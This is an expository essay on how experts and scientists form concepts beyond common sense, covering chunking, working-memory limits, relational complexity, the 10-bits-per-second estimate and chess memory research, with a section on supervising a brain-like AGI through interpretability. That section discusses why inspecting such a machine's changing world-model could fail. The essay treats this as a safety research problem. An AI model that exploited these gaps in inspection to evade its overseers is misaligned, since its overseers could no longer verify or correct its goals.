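# How expertise and science carry concepts beyond common sense, and what that suggests about brain-like AI

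## What it means for a concept to outgrow common sense

Where a beginner at chess sees pieces on squares, a master looking at the same board can see a king short of defenders, a pawn that will need guarding for the rest of the game, and perhaps two moves worth thinking about. In one experiment described in the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), a master who looked at a board for five seconds put 16 pieces back in place, while a novice replaced four. Yet both learned the game with the same kind of brain. *How People Learn* attributes the gap between experts and novices more to acquired knowledge, which changes what a person notices, than to general abilities such as memory or intelligence. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked strong players to think aloud over positions, concluded that experience lets people see directly what they once had to work out.

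Psychologists study this as expertise, and they have found similar skills in radiologists, computer programmers and electronics technicians. Scientific concepts go further beyond common sense. A physicist's idea of a quantum state has no counterpart in the life of someone who never studied physics, and explaining it properly means explaining many other ideas first. People came to think about quantum states through ordinary learning, with books, teachers and a lot of time, rather than through an ability that evolved for the purpose.

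### Concepts and common sense

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and notes that philosophers and psychologists still argue about what kind of thing they are. Shea (2024), in an encyclopedia article called *Concepts*, defines a concept as a mental representation, something physical in the brain, that refers to things in the world and that a person can combine freely with other concepts in deliberate thought. For example, someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji.

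The requirement that concepts combine freely excludes some of what brains learn. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but they can hear it without having any representation of "r" that they could use in reasoning. A person may therefore learn to see or hear very fine differences without gaining a concept in Shea's sense.

Shea also distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the body of information a person uses to recognize and think about something. A patient may believe that arthritis can occur in muscles, while the doctor knows that it is an inflammation of the joints. On the theory of reference that Shea sets out, both are thinking about the same disease, so the patient is mistaken about arthritis rather than talking about something else. An expert can therefore go beyond a layperson in two ways. The expert may have a far richer conception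 for a concept that everyone shares, as a cardiologist does with the heart, or may have a concept that the layperson lacks, such as ejection fraction, the share of the blood in a heart chamber that one beat pumps out.

A common-sense concept is one that people acquire in everyday life without special training, such as chair, promise or debt. This definition doesn't require people to agree about the concept, which is useful because such agreement can't be assumed. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, from a social science laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts analysed ratings from 2,046 people because there was little evidence on whether the things people call common sense are in fact common.

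A human-recognizable concept is one that a person could learn to apply and reason with, given adequate teaching. This class is much wider than common sense. It includes ejection fraction, which took one clause to explain, and quantum states, which physics students learn to calculate with every year. A concept can be entirely outside common sense and still be human-recognizable, and what follows depends on that distinction. People learn concepts beyond common sense all the time, but it is much harder to say whether anything could form a concept that is not human-recognizable.

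### Learnable, statable, surveyable

A concept's distance from common sense is a poor guide to whether other people can follow it. Three tests help to check directly whether the concept can be shared.

A concept is learnable if an outsider can acquire it through teaching. Someone born unable to tell red from green can study optics for decades and still be unable to pick out ripe strawberries by their hue. A concept is statable if the people who have it can say what it is. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example that is not statable: a charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of learned rules of thumb that are hard to put into words. A concept or a proof is surveyable if one person can hold all of it in mind and check it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours suffice for any flat map is not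 surveyable, because it relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations.

A concept or skill can pass one of these tests and fail another. A skill can be learnable even if its practitioner can't state it, as an apprentice may learn by watching a salesperson what the salesperson could never write in a manual. Conversely, the National Research Council warns that knowing a discipline thoroughly does not guarantee being able to teach it. A reader might also understand any single configuration in the map proof without being able to survey them all.

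A concept is statable, in the loose sense needed here, if a person can say enough for a listener to begin using it correctly. Requiring a definition would exclude nearly every concept, probably including "chair". Psychologists once supposed that a concept was a definition, a list of conditions that together settle what falls under it. As Shea recounts, they could find satisfactory definitions for only a few concepts, and experiments gave no sign that people sort things by definition. People instead use typical features, remembered examples and small theories about what causes what.

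Concepts can become easier to state as they move away from everyday life. In the sixth chapter of *Thinking and Speech*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky reported that schoolchildren were more consciously aware of the scientific concepts they met in lessons than of the concepts they had picked up for themselves. This makes some sense, because a teacher introduces a scientific concept in words and ties it to other concepts from the start, while a child may use the word "brother" for years before anyone asks what a brother is.

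Human history can't provide an example of a concept that no human could learn, because every concept anyone has described was learned by at least one person. Researchers can measure how long experts take to learn a concept, how few people manage it and how badly they explain it afterwards. Using those measurements to draw conclusions about concepts that no human could learn is extrapolation.

How much one person can survey depends on memory, which psychologists divide into two stores. Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is thinking about, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Long-term memory holds far more and keeps what a person has learned, often for life. A chunk is a familiar group of elements that is stored in long-term memory and recalled as one unit. A reader of English can hold "crocodile" as a single item, while someone who does not know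 the word has to hold nine letters. The National Research Council describes electronics technicians who, unlike novices, could redraw large parts of a complex circuit diagram after seeing it for a few seconds, because they recognised several resistors and capacitors together as an amplifier. The technicians did not need a larger working memory, since each item they held in it contained more. Chunks also help to explain why experts are hard to follow, since a listener who lacks the expert's chunks has to attend to many parts at once where the expert handles one item.

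### A machine that learns as the brain does

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that could figure things out and get things done across the whole range of human activity, as people can. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays he has continued to revise, Byrnes considers one possible kind. He supposes that programmers someday build an AGI that learns and thinks on principles like those of the human brain. The opening essay, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, defines an AGI as brain-like if its code uses ingredients similar to those that give people general intelligence, and if it can do the same kinds of intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. The programmers might copy these ingredients from the brain or discover them independently.

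The definition of "brain-like" AI does not require simulated neurons, consciousness, or a copy of every part of the brain, though the term might suggest them. Byrnes points out that some people born without a cerebellum still hold jobs and live independently, so he expects programmers to leave out whatever parts they can do without.

They would keep a division of the brain into two parts. Byrnes calls the larger one the Learning Subsystem and estimates that it makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes holds that these parts learn from scratch, meaning that their output is at first no more useful to the animal than chance, like that of an artificial neural network with random initial settings. Genes supply the rules of learning, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how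 fast each region learns, while experience supplies the content. This content builds up into a world-model, the learned internal structure that a brain or an AI uses to represent and predict its surroundings.

The smaller part is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which Byrnes describes in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026). Its reactions are built in, and it sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses differences in these rewards to explain why a human cortex and a squirrel cortex end up so different despite running roughly similar learning rules. One gets a reward for high social status, say, and the other for burying nuts in autumn. The Steering Subsystem is mostly fixed but has a few adjustable settings. For instance, a circuit in the rat hypothalamus raises the animal's appetite for salt after repeated shortages. The Steering Subsystem has no direct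 access to ideas like debt, popularity or soy sauce, which are in the world-model. In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would write the steering part themselves and could make it reward almost anything.

The last ingredient is continual learning, which means learning without separate phases for training and use. Developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, typically adjust its internal settings during training and then leave them alone while people use it. A brain keeps learning as it is used, so a doctor in her thirtieth year of practice is still changing the world-model she uses to treat patients. A brain-like AGI would also keep changing its world-model for as long as it ran.

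The claim about learning from scratch is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists would accept it. He cites studies suggesting that the brainstem and neighbouring regions control most of what newborns do, before the cortex takes over. He also argues that the adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of the tiny neurons called granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each of their connections, so some of the wiring is probably random and useless until the brain learns what to do with it. But most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept explaining things, which is a real reason but hard for anyone else to check. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker take the opposing view that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules for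 particular tasks. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* is more favourable to the hypothesis, and was written by a researcher who had himself proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain.

Neither view in this dispute guarantees that a machine with humanlike learning would start from human common sense, let alone stay near it. If Byrnes is right, people share common sense because they have similar bodies and rewards and learn from a similar world, and a machine might lack some of these. If his opponents are right, people share it partly because they inherit it, and a machine that copied only the learning rules would lack the inherited part.

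### The question, and who needs the answer

People develop concepts far from common sense within one lifetime. If the same kind of learning ran for far longer, would people still recognize the concepts it produced, or would some be impossible to teach to anyone?

Byrnes gives one reason to take the second possibility seriously. Human brains invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in the environment where they evolved, so he argues that the brain's learning rules must be fairly simple and general. If they are, it is not obvious why they should stop at the concepts people have reached. But the phrase "within one lifetime" overstates what one brain does alone. A physics student can learn quantum mechanics in a few years because other people spent centuries working towards it and then wrote textbooks. Any comparison between a person and a long-running machine has to allow for this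 inheritance, since human learning has already accumulated over many lifetimes.

The answer matters most to people who would have to supervise such a machine. Suppose its programmers want it to work on curing Alzheimer's disease. If the machine learned from scratch, the abstract concept "curing Alzheimer's" would be somewhere in an enormous world-model that no human wrote or labelled. To check that the machine was pursuing that aim and not another, the programmers would need to find the concept and recognize it. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems, tries to make this possible. Byrnes supports the work but doubts that anyone should rely on it alone. Some entries in the world-model may be hard to understand, as the salesperson's rules of thumb are. Even if each entry were intelligible, there would be millions of them. The contents would also keep changing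 as the machine learned, so an inspection could soon be out of date, and a firm that kept pausing its machine to look inside might lose to a competitor that did not. In the terms used above, his first worry is about whether the machine's concepts are learnable and statable, and his second is about whether its world-model is surveyable. He also expects such a machine to keep inventing its own concepts.

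Byrnes concludes too quickly that the data in the world-model will not be human-interpretable, on the grounds that humans never put it there. Nobody put labelled concepts into a child's cortex either, yet children and their parents understand one another well enough. A missing label makes a concept hard to find without making it foreign. An inspector who finally located an entry might discover that it meant "tyre", something no one had thought of before but could learn in an afternoon, or something she could not grasp with any amount of help. Only in the last case would the machine have gone beyond human-recognizable concepts.

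In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announced the latest revision of his series, Byrnes put superintelligent brain-like AGI 5 to 25 years away, but allowed that it might take less time or more. There may or may not be much time to work on this.

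## How much a person can hold in mind at once

A person can keep adding to long-term memory for a lifetime, but working memory stays small. If some concepts are too complex for anyone to grasp, this limit is a plausible reason.

### From seven items to four

The best-known estimate of how much a person can hold in mind at once is about seven items. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, discussed experiments in which people heard one tone from a set and had to identify it. Their answers conveyed about 2.5 bits of information. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so 2.5 bits is enough to tell apart about six tones.

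If memory also had a fixed capacity in bits, people should remember many more binary digits than words, because a word rules out far more alternatives than a 0 or a 1. Miller reported that people could repeat about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words, a much smaller difference than this predicts. Memory seemed to hold a certain number of chunks, however much information each one contained. He also described people who learned to group binary digits in fives and name each group as an ordinary number, such as 21 for 10101. With practice, they could repeat as many as 40 binary digits.

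The figure of seven reflects people's memory habits as well as the size of the store, though. Someone trying to remember a phone number, for example, will usually repeat it silently and look for familiar groups in it. A 2001 review by the American psychologist Nelson Cowan focused on experiments that prevented such habits and put the limit at about four chunks. In some, people say "the" over and over during the test, which stops them from silently rehearsing the items. In others, a list is read out quickly and stops without warning, so that nobody can plan how to group it.

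In 2009 Cowan and a colleague taught people some words in pairs and others singly before testing them on lists. When people had to keep saying "the", they remembered about three units, whether a unit was one word or a learned pair. Cowan's later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items.

Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. In one theory, it has a fixed number of slots, and an item that doesn't get one is lost. In the other, it has a single resource that people can divide among any number of items, so each extra item makes their memory of the rest less exact. In a typical experiment, a person sees several coloured squares and later has to pick the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. The slot theory predicts that people will start guessing at random once there are more squares than slots, while the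 resource theory predicts that their errors will grow gradually as squares are added.

In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) argues that the limit is instead on memory for bindings, the temporary links between items and their places. He gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word picked at random. They made more mistakes on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word that was not on it. He analysed the answers with two models, one that assumed all-or-nothing memory and one that assumed memories of varying strength, and concluded that longer lists damaged memory for the bindings but left memory for the words intact. Bindings matter for concepts too, because to think that Anji loves Bryce, and not the reverse, a person has to link each of them to the right role.

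### Counting related variables

If people are limited by how many links they can hold in mind, counting items could miss much of what makes an idea hard. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed counting the variables that a person must consider together to grasp a relation, which they called its relational complexity. For example, a diner's choice of restaurant may depend on how much money she has, which is a relation between two variables. If the importance of the occasion changes how much her money matters, the relation has three. If hunger also makes her extravagant, except when she is really poor, it has four.

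The measure applies to the hardest single step of a task, so counting a box of peas has low complexity however many peas there are. Some short problems have high complexity, such as "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" The answer is Wednesday, but most people find the question annoying because they have to relate several of its parts before they can break it into steps.

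Variables count separately toward the limit on what a person can hold in mind only if separating them would lose information. If people always play tennis at the school and soccer at the park, the game determines the place, whoever is playing. A person can then remember two simple relations, who plays which game and where each game is played, instead of one complicated relation. But if Mark sometimes plays soccer at the school and John never does, a person has to consider the player and the game together to know where they might play.

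Halford and his colleagues argued that adults can handle about four variables at once, and called this a soft limit because it varies between people and studies. They drew partly on the research about chunks, and also cited a survey of academics and graduate students who had experience with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on others. When asked for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. The proposed limit applies to deliberate reasoning. Vision handles far more at once, but people cannot change how it works by thinking, as they can with their approach to a problem.

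### An experiment with cakes

People sometimes misjudge what they can do, so Halford tested the limit with Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics, such as cakes, to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. Each participant chose the wording that correctly completed a description. The graphs showed interactions between variables because variables that interact are hard to interpret one at a time.

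They also tried to keep the amount of material equal. For example, they compared one three-way interaction, shown with eight bars, with a pair of two-way interactions, shown with eight bars in total. If people found the three-way problem harder, the number of bars could not be the reason.

Here is an interaction of the same type, with made-up ratings out of ten:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
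|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Among plain cakes, the preference for fresh ones is 2 points larger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. Among iced cakes, it is 5 points larger. The 3-point difference between these increases is a three-way interaction. It already takes some effort to say what the 3 measures, because it is a difference between two increases in a preference.

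Now suppose these were all low-fat cakes and a second table gives the ratings for rich ones. To check for a four-way interaction, the reader has to work out the corresponding number for the second table and compare it with 3, while remembering what both numbers mean. A fifth variable, such as whether the person eating is a child, would require four tables and 32 ratings.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way problems, and they did no better than chance on five-way problems. They also became less confident. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press report on the study, quotes participants as saying "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track".

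The exact limit depends on how variables are counted. In the 1998 paper, the outcome is also a variable, so a three-way interaction involves four variables. The 2005 experiment put the limit at four-way interactions, which would involve five variables by the same count. The wording of the problems may explain the difference, since it encouraged people to treat a preference for fresh cakes as a single thing, which would merge the outcome with one of the other variables.

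Four related variables are not always difficult to handle. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) asked 220 students to put letters in order from clues such as "B is less than G". With no time limit and no notes, the students averaged 9.66 out of 10 on problems with three letters and 9.52 on problems with four. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Students can probably build an ordering one letter at a time, an approach that Halford's team tried to prevent.

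### Two ways round the limit

Most people understand many things with more than four variables. Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe two methods that make this possible.

One way to hold less in mind at once is segmentation, which means breaking a task into steps and doing them in sequence. To add 79 and 86, a child first adds 9 and 6, writes down 5 and carries 1, and only then adds the tens. But working out the steps requires some grasp of how the parts of the task are related, so a person may be unable to find a method that she could easily follow once a teacher showed it to her.

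The other method is conceptual chunking, in which a person collapses several variables into one. Velocity, defined as distance divided by time, relates three variables, but a driver who glances at the speedometer only has to think about one. She can then use velocity as a single variable to understand acceleration, and acceleration as a single variable to understand force. Halford and colleagues argue that people can keep building higher-level concepts this way without handling more than four variables at once.

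After conceptual chunking, a person can't examine the relations inside a unit while it is collapsed. The speedometer doesn't show a driver how her speed would change if she covered the same distance in half the time. To work that out, she has to bring back distance and time, so she is thinking about three variables again. The loss is temporary, and nothing is lost if the variable she folds in never changes. Someone reasoning with a highly compressed concept can't check everything that went into it at the same time, which may be one reason experts often need a moment to explain an idea they use without effort.

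People who can use neither method may fall back on a simpler version of the problem. They may not notice they have done so, because the simpler version will often give the right answer. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that workers under pressure might simplify in this way and make the wrong decision.

### Can training enlarge working memory?

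One student trained himself to repeat nearly 80 digits by turning them into running times and other familiar chunks. A larger memory store should also help with unfamiliar tasks, so his score alone doesn't show that practice enlarged his.

The evidence that training working memory improves broader abilities such as reasoning is weak. A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme statistically pooled 145 experimental comparisons from earlier studies. People who had trained their working memory did better on other tests of working memory soon afterwards. But when the comparison group had also done some kind of training, there was no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues did find a small improvement in reasoning. It looked only at training on the n-back task, in which people watch a stream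 of items and say whether each one matches the item a certain number of places earlier.

Better scores on similar memory tests could come from better strategies as easily as from greater memory capacity. Even the favourable result is far too small to suggest that training could raise someone's limit from four variables to eight.

### Ten bits per second

Working memory limits how much people can consider at once. People also take in information slowly, which limits how much they can learn over time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from many kinds of activity and estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

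The first example is a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the characters are random. The rate is similar in a task that depends less on finger speed. A competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorize one of about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or 65 bits of information. A recent record-holder memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

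The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, with reading at 28 to 45. A factor of five hardly matters to them, because they want to explain why the senses take in about a hundred million times more information than people use. It would matter more to someone estimating how long a subject takes to learn.

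Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the estimate counts only choices that change the result of a task, so it excludes a typist's control of her finger muscles. Whether a faster stream of plans or meanings underlies these choices is still an open question.

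Another objection is that people absorb a lot without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a world where edges covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, a fact that takes only about two bits to learn. This reply works for simple statistics of a scene, but it seems less convincing for things like faces, since people learn to recognize a great many, each different.

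Taken at face value, a rate of 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day over 80 years comes to about two gigabytes. This suggests that a person can deliberately learn only a limited amount and that every concept takes up part of it, though the total shouldn't be treated as a measurement of what a person knows.

### Does the limit put some concepts out of reach?

People can relate only about four variables at once, and some relations involve more and can't be split without loss. By this argument, some concepts must be beyond human understanding. Halford drew a similar conclusion, telling the University of Queensland that humans can conceive of at most four dimensions and so couldn't understand a five-dimensional world.

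Yet mathematicians have studied spaces of five and more dimensions since the nineteenth century. To find the distance between two points in five dimensions, a student squares the difference along each dimension, adds up the five results and takes the square root. She doesn't have to picture five directions at right angles to one another. Halford might say that she doesn't really understand the space, which is true if understanding means seeing all its relations at once, but hardly anyone understands a car engine by that standard. The student can use the concept and reason with it, which is enough to make it human-recognizable.

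Writing makes much of this possible, but only when it reduces how much a person has to consider at once. The participants in the 2005 experiment had the data in front of them in graphs and still couldn't interpret a five-way interaction. The last column of the cake table helps because it replaces two ratings with one number. With five variables, someone could subtract the 32 ratings in pairs, then subtract the results in pairs, and so on until one number was left. That number measures the five-way interaction. A patient twelve-year-old could do this, since it takes only 31 subtractions of two numbers each.

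Halford, Wilson and Phillips anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that giving each combination of values its own label can reduce any relation to simpler ones, but objected that a person must already process the whole relation to assign the labels. They also thought people were unlikely to have suitable labels ready for an unfamiliar problem. Both objections apply to someone working alone and in her head. With help, she can read the labels from a table or be taught a method that took someone else years to find.

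The twelve-year-old may have no idea what her answer means. She could learn to say that it measures how much one difference depends on another, and so on down through the levels, and then test her understanding by changing some of the ratings. She would build up the concept in pieces, without ever holding all of it in mind. In practice, the number of pieces can also become a problem, as it did with the four-colour proof.

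The limit on speed gives a better argument that some concepts are impossible for anyone to learn. If 40 yes-or-no variables together determine a yes-or-no outcome with no pattern, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and learning the outcome of each at 10 bits per second would take about 3,500 years without sleep. But a list of those outcomes is probably not a concept, because it contains nothing to understand beyond its entries.

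A more serious possibility, between the cakes and the list, is a relation with a real pattern that can't be broken into small steps, and in which every way of collapsing the variables hides something that matters. A mind with a much larger working memory might find the pattern obvious. People might be able to use a formula for it and check the answers, but never work out for themselves why the formula was right.

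## How chess players build chunks

Most research on the structure of chunks has used chess players. Chess is useful for this because ratings measure skill fairly precisely, databases of games show which positions players often encounter, and experimenters can rearrange the pieces. This research has produced a theory of chunk learning detailed enough to run as a computer program.

### Five seconds at the board

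Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters looked no further ahead than weaker players and considered about as many moves, but remembered positions much better. He showed players a position from a master game they did not know for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Gobet reports in *Expert Memory* (1998) that de Groot's grandmaster put back 93 per cent of the pieces on average, while the weakest player, still a strong amateur, barely managed half.

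Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the task with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. *How People Learn* quotes this experiment's figures of 16 pieces for the master and four for the beginner. The club player recalled about eight. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions, and the master had no advantage. So he didn't have a better memory in general. He didn't rely on remembering particular games either. In a further test he recognized four of nine positions from published games, but recalled those four hardly better than the other five.

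Later experiments slightly changed the result for random boards. Gobet and the American psychologist Herbert Simon pooled about a dozen of them and found that masters placed 5.5 pieces on average, against 2.6 for the weakest players. A small advantage makes sense if masters know a great many patterns, because a few will appear on a random board by chance.

Chase and Simon used a second task to find out which pieces belonged together in a player's memory. Players copied a position that stayed in view and could glance back at it whenever they liked. They usually placed the pieces from a single glance less than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory task as the boundary between two chunks.

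They tested this rule by looking at how the pieces were related on the board. Two pieces can be related because one attacks or defends the other, they stand on neighbouring squares, or they share a colour or type. Pieces that a player placed in quick succession had far more of these relations than chance would produce, while pieces placed on either side of a long pause had about as many as two pieces picked at random.

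The master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, and the beginner's contained 2.4. The master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 compared with the beginner's 5.3. Chase and Simon had not expected this, because if everyone has the same working memory, experts should have bigger chunks but not more of them.

### A network of tests

Chase and Simon proposed that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, while the contents stay in long-term memory. A player must then quickly find the right label among thousands. EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), an earlier program by Simon and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, finds the label through a network of tests, like a game of twenty questions. *Representational Tenets for Memory Athletics* (2023) describes the network as an index to long-term memory. CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures), a later program from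 the same family, applies the idea to chess.

Chess players name each square with a letter for its column and a number for its row. A very common pattern has White's king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. When CHREST looks at this corner of the board, it sends the pattern through the network from the top. One test might check for a pawn on f2, and the result determines which branch the pattern follows to the next test. Each test takes about a hundredth of a second. The path ends at a chunk, and the program compares the chunk's contents with the board.

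This comparison determines what the program learns. If the stored chunk has a pawn on h2 but the pawn on the board has moved to h3, the program takes about eight seconds to add a new test and a new branch, so that it can tell the two patterns apart next time. If the stored chunk is right but incomplete, for example because it contains only the three pawns, the program takes one or two seconds to add the king. Chunks grow in this way, and they can also combine into larger ones.

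A chunk that the program meets often, with variations, can become a template. Suppose many branches below the castled king differ only in where the knight stands. The program then gives the chunk an open slot for the knight instead of keeping a separate chunk for each square. It can fill the slot in a second or less. Slots can also hold plans or likely moves. The template's core stays the same from one game to the next.

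In the recall task, a player sees the board for five seconds. That is too short to create a new chunk, so he has to rely on chunks he already has, plus whatever he can add to them.

### One position, two explanations

The original theory gave a master room for about seven chunks of at most four or five pieces. Template theory, which Gobet and Simon proposed in 1996, gives him room for only three visual chunks, but one of them can be very large. Here is how each theory might explain a master's recall of an invented position with 26 pieces:

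| Pieces on the board | Number | Seven small chunks | Three large chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's king and three pawns in front | 4 | first chunk | template core |
| Black's king and three pawns in front | 4 | second chunk | template core |
| White's central pawn and the knight guarding it | 2 | third chunk | template core |
| Black's central pawn | 1 | forgotten | template core |
| White's two rooks | 2 | fourth chunk | template slot |
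| Black's two rooks | 2 | fifth chunk | template slot |
| White's queen and bishop, aimed at Black's king | 2 | sixth chunk | second chunk |
| Two black pawns on the far side, with a bishop | 3 | seventh chunk | third chunk |
| Everything else | 6 | forgotten | forgotten |
| Total recalled | | 19 | 20 |

The totals are almost the same, so we can't tell which theory is right from how many pieces a master recalls from one board. The first seven chunks of Chase and Simon's master averaged 17 pieces in all. But showing a master a second board should distinguish the theories. Seven small chunks fill working memory, so anything new should push them out, but a master with a template could keep just its label and have room for two more boards.

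### Why the theory changed

Masters can remember positions from several boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. The players recalled a smaller share of the pieces as the number of boards rose, but the strong ones still recalled more than the original theory allowed. With practice, one master worked up to nine boards, with accuracy above 70 per cent and as many as 160 pieces placed correctly. According to Gobet, the master had learned a memory trick based on the names of famous players, so his score reflects that training and isn't typical of masters.

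Distraction also impaired recall less than expected. The psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even finding the best move in a different chess position did not significantly reduce their recall. Some of the information must have reached long-term memory within seconds, which template slots would allow.

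Chase and Simon may have found so many small chunks because their players picked up real pieces, and a hand can hold only a few. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, therefore tested four masters, four club players and four novices both with real pieces and on a computer, where they placed pieces with a mouse. The masters' largest chunk in a position was typically about 15 pieces on the computer but only seven or eight on a real board. Players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks on the computer. With real pieces, masters appeared to recall 4.5, yet they remembered equally well either way. Pauses to collect more pieces seem to have made one large chunk look like several small ones.

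This fits the estimate of about four units in working memory reasonably well, and even suggests that the estimate is a little high. But the two-second rule could also make chunks look too large, because a player who moves quickly from one chunk to the next will appear to have recalled a single big one.

People can form large chunks without years of play. Gobet and Jackson's *In Search of Templates* describes training two psychology students who did not know the rules of chess. In each of fifteen sessions, the students studied 20 positions for 90 seconds each, then tried to recall a different set after seeing each position for five seconds. Their scores on real positions rose from less than 20 per cent to about 40, quickly at first and then more slowly. They rarely recalled more than three chunks, but their largest chunks grew to nearly ten pieces. Their recall of random positions did not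 reliably improve.

The program CHREST, given the same positions as the students for the same amounts of time, ended with about 5,000 chunks and a little over 100 templates. It reproduced the general shape of the students' progress without any change to its settings, though it learned more slowly than one of them and formed smaller chunks. The students probably noticed patterns such as diagonal lines of pawns, while the program first learned a piece, then its column, then its row.

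### Fifty thousand patterns

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin extrapolated from an early program to estimate that a grandmaster knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Writers usually quote 50,000, which is about the vocabulary of an educated adult. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 2,500 might be enough, because one chunk could perhaps cover the same arrangement, such as a bishop defended by a pawn, wherever it stands and whichever side it belongs to.

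Gobet and Simon tested this with mirror images in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (1996). Reflecting a board from left to right preserves every attack and defence but puts the pieces on unfamiliar squares. If chunks recorded only relations, recall should not suffer. Masters recalled 77 per cent of the pieces when left and right were in their usual places and 63 per cent when they were switched. Weaker players also recalled less when the sides were switched. None of the 25 players seemed to realize what had happened to the positions. Exchanging only the colours made little difference.

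In a simplified version of CHREST that stored every chunk with its exact squares, the average drop was 11 percentage points, compared with 10 for the human players. Gobet and Simon concluded that players' chunks include location and that 50,000 was a reasonable estimate after all.

The first conclusion is stronger than the second. In the simulation, the drop reached its full size when the program had only about 2,500 chunks and stayed there as the number rose to 70,000, so it is weak evidence of how many chunks a master has. The drop removes Holding's reason for a low number, but 50,000 remains an extrapolation. Masters still recalled well over half of a reversed board, perhaps because they recognize many patterns that look much the same on either side, or because they have some of the more general knowledge that Holding had in mind.

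Recall in the simulation also rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks. On that curve, going from 1,000 chunks to 10,000 improves recall as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. A beginner can make quick progress, but an expert has to learn far more patterns, and rarer ones, to improve by the same amount.

### Memory without a fixed number of chunks

Another theory of expertise came from research on memory for digits. William Chase and the Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson trained the student, known as S.F., who turned digits into running times. At first he could recall about seven digits, read out at one per second. After some 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could recall 79. He took the digits in groups of three or four, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast time for a mile. He used ages and dates for groups that made no sense as times. When the experimenters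 switched to letters, he could recall only about six.

Running times alone can't explain the result, because 79 digits make about 20 groups, far too many for working memory. S.F. had also learned to arrange the groups in a fixed order, nested in larger groups, and he used this arrangement, which Chase and Ericsson called a retrieval structure, to find each one again. At the end of a session he could still recall most of what he had heard that day, so he was evidently storing it in long-term memory. *Representational Tenets for Memory Athletics* makes a similar argument about waiters who remember many orders despite constant distraction, a feat early chunking theories couldn't explain.

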